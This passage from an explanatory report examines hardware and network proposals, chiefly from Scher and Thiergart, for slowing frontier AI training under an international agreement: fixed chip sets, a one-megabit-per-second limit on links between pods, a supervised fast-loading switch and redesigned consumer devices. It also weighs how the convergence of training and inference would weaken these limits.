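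### Fast links within a fixed set

An agreement could limit the number of chips that work together instead of examining each chip's calculations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls fast communication between chips a key requirement for training the most advanced models, and therefore an important point for enforcement. In the fixed-set proposal, the factory gives each chip fast links to a small, permanent group of others, for example 128. Links to all other chips are slow. Scher and Thiergart trace this proposal to work by Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND and by Aarne and colleagues.

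Meta needed about 72 days to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs. 128 of those GPUs have more than enough memory to run the model, but would need about 25 years to pretrain it.

The factory could build this limit into the wiring, or a FlexHEG could encrypt everything a chip sends so that only the other chips in its set can read it. Either way, the owner needs new hardware. Scher and Thiergart quote an expert's estimate from Aarne and colleagues that the technology could be at least two years away.

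A permanent set has practical drawbacks for inference as well. If a chip fails, an ordinary spare can't replace it, because the spare doesn't belong to the set. The best set size also changes as models change. DeepSeek already uses units of at least 320 GPUs to generate answers, so sets fixed at 128 chips in 2024 would have made that service less efficient. A larger set would leave room for such models but would shorten the 25 years.

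### One megabit per second

Network equipment could impose a similar limit without new AI chips. The owner would group existing chips into pods, with fast links inside each pod and a very slow connection to everything outside. Scher and Thiergart rate this as the most feasible of the six barriers and calculate how slow the connection would have to be.

Their calculation starts from the gradient traffic of Llama 3.1 405B. With the hundredfold cuts they expect in both the size and the frequency of the exchanges, each pod would send 8.12 GB every 620 seconds:

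8.12 GB ÷ 620 seconds = 13.1 MB per second

The proposal is meant to make training take about a hundred times as long as it would with fast links. It therefore limits communication to 125 KB per second, or 1 megabit per second, in each direction. This is a hundredth of 13.1 MB per second, rounded down from 131 KB. At that speed an exchange of 8.12 GB takes about 18 hours, while the chips need only about ten minutes to calculate between exchanges. A run like Meta's would then take roughly 21 years. Inference can continue as before, since it needs an estimated 85 KB per second at most.

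The assumption of a hundred times fewer exchanges comes from the DiLoCo experiments, and the one about compression comes from CocktailSGD, a method that shrank gradients 117-fold without harming fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two is imprecise, but it seems cautious so far, because the resulting 10,000-fold reduction in traffic is larger than two more recent results. Epoch AI puts the reduction from Streaming DiLoCo at about 100-fold, and Covenant-72B's groups reduced their uploads about 2,200-fold compared with sending 16-bit gradients at every step.

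The limit is now too low for the fastest inference systems described earlier, which take in up to 2.4 MB of text per second for every 128 GPUs, about 19 times what it allows. If an agreement raised the limit to 2.4 MB per second, the training run in the example would take only about five and a half times as long as with fast links, or 13 months. That might still deter a country in a hurry, but the slowdown is far smaller than the intended factor of a hundred.

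Compressing the text to one bit per token would restore most of the margin, because the limit could then be about 140 KB per second, which would make training about 94 times slower. Scher and Thiergart also suggest smaller pods for owners with faster inference, because fewer chips process fewer tokens. Neither change would help much with video.

Scher and Thiergart also test the limit against pipeline parallelism, where pods exchange activations instead of gradients. Suppose 128 pods train a very deep model that is only 5,000 numbers wide, with each number taking 16 bits. A connection of 1 megabit per second carries 1,000,000 ÷ (16 × 5,000) = 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression made this a hundred times faster, the pods could train on only 1,250 tokens per second, about 1/2,000 of the rate in Meta's run. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take 25 years. They caution that larger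 models are only modestly wider, so this traffic grows more slowly than model size.

They also mention a possible restriction for clusters that divide a model in this way. Inference never sends an error signal back, so the network could allow data to flow in only one direction. It would still need a return path for each generated token, which goes back to the first layer as the next input, but this path could be very slow because a token is far smaller than an error signal.

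### Exceptions for loading models

A strict limit would also slow down loading a model. At 125 KB per second, loading the 810 GB of Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days, slightly longer than Meta took to pretrain it, so changing models would be impractical.

Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a physical switch with a slow and a fast setting, which inspectors and cameras can check. The fast setting might be available once every 48 hours, and at 400 gigabits per second it would load the model in about 16 seconds. This solves the practical problem, but the switch limits the owner only as long as someone supervises its use, whereas slow equipment by itself would do so at all times.

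Adjustable equipment has other advantages. The parties could change the limit as training methods and models changed, or remove it if large training runs became safe. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, weights or data. The equipment could also restrict inference on very large models, since a pod of four GPUs doesn't have enough memory for them.

But a country that left the agreement could install faster equipment. Scher and Thiergart accept that a limit meant to last for decades would need to be more permanent. Fixed sets come closer to that, because their owner would have to replace the chips to get around the limit. Scher and Thiergart add that on-chip mechanisms would not last for decades against an openly hostile country either, since it could eventually build its own chips.

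### Redesigning phones and laptops

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group known for its detailed scenarios of how AI might develop, extended the idea to consumer devices in *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* offers its scenario, Plan A, as a recommendation, not as a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In data centres, Plan A would remove the network that carries gradients between racks and limit the one that carries prompts and answers. Scher and Thiergart's slow links work on the same principle. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's other rules for AI chips include registration, inspections and eventually a cryptographic way for either government to halt the chips. The plan would rely on cruder switches until that technology is ready.

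Phones and laptops would be unrestricted at first. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, too many to assemble in secret. The danger would increase if an economic boom led factories to make far more of them. If production was heading for about twice today's level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s, governments could limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. They could also do both, requiring permits for ordinary chips and allowing unlimited production of redesigned ones.

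Astral Codex Ten expects manufacturers to choose the redesign, but doesn't explain what it would involve. Existing devices suggest that it would be difficult. Apple's Neural Engine has no operation for the backward pass, but Bryngelson still trained small networks on it. Phones and laptops also contain graphics processors, which need fast, programmable arithmetic for games and video and can use it for training too. If a manufacturer put a fixed-weight chip in a phone for its AI functions, the phone's graphics processor could still be used for training.

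A redesign would therefore probably either lock part of the graphics processor or make training more expensive. Training on consumer devices is already much more expensive because they have little memory and slow connections, so Plan A can leave them alone for now. A redesign would only have to keep training on them expensive as the number of devices grew.

### When training becomes mostly inference

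The main objection to these proposals is that training and inference are converging. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pretraining, but say that agreements may later have to deal with post-training or inference. They describe a possible future in which developers use most of their computing power to generate synthetic data and only a small part to update weights. A limit on links between pods would not slow the data generation. Reinforcement learning is already close to this balance, since rollouts took from about 40 to more than 95 percent of the time in the measurements described earlier.

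Better algorithms would weaken the limits too. Ansari lists gains in efficiency among the main threats to any control based on computing power. If a new method needed a tenth of the computation for the same results, a fixed set of 128 chips could train a model as good as Llama 3.1 405B in two and a half years instead of 25. If the chips were also ten times as fast, training would take three months.

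One reply is that some chips must still train on the generated data. In the earlier example, where developers discard two thirds of their rollouts, inference occupies 89 percent of the chips, and the other 11 percent must be able to update weights. A project with 100,000 chips would therefore need 11,000 training chips. An agreement could still hold such a project back by controlling these chips, but it would have to count them more accurately as their share fell. At 1 percent, the project would need only 1,000.

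Pretraining has not converged with inference as much as reinforcement learning has. Reinforcement learning took only 1.4 percent of the GPU-hours for the Indian-language model described earlier, though the share at leading companies may be much higher. Even so, a country that could run models but not pretrain them would depend on someone else for a model to start reinforcement learning from.

Training and inference hardware have converged partly by choice. Companies keep training functions in their inference chips because flexible chips are easier to sell and stay useful for longer. A government that ordered chips for an agreement could leave those functions out and accept the drawbacks. A chip with fixed weights could not rewrite them however training methods changed, although its owner could still use it to generate data for training models on other chips.

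Limits on links have no such protection, because they depend entirely on the difference in traffic between training and inference. Scher and Thiergart think better methods of distributed training are unlikely to close the gap between gradient traffic and token traffic, but they expect that the parties would have to adjust the limit as methods change. They concede that no limit would work if training ever needed less traffic between pods than inference does.
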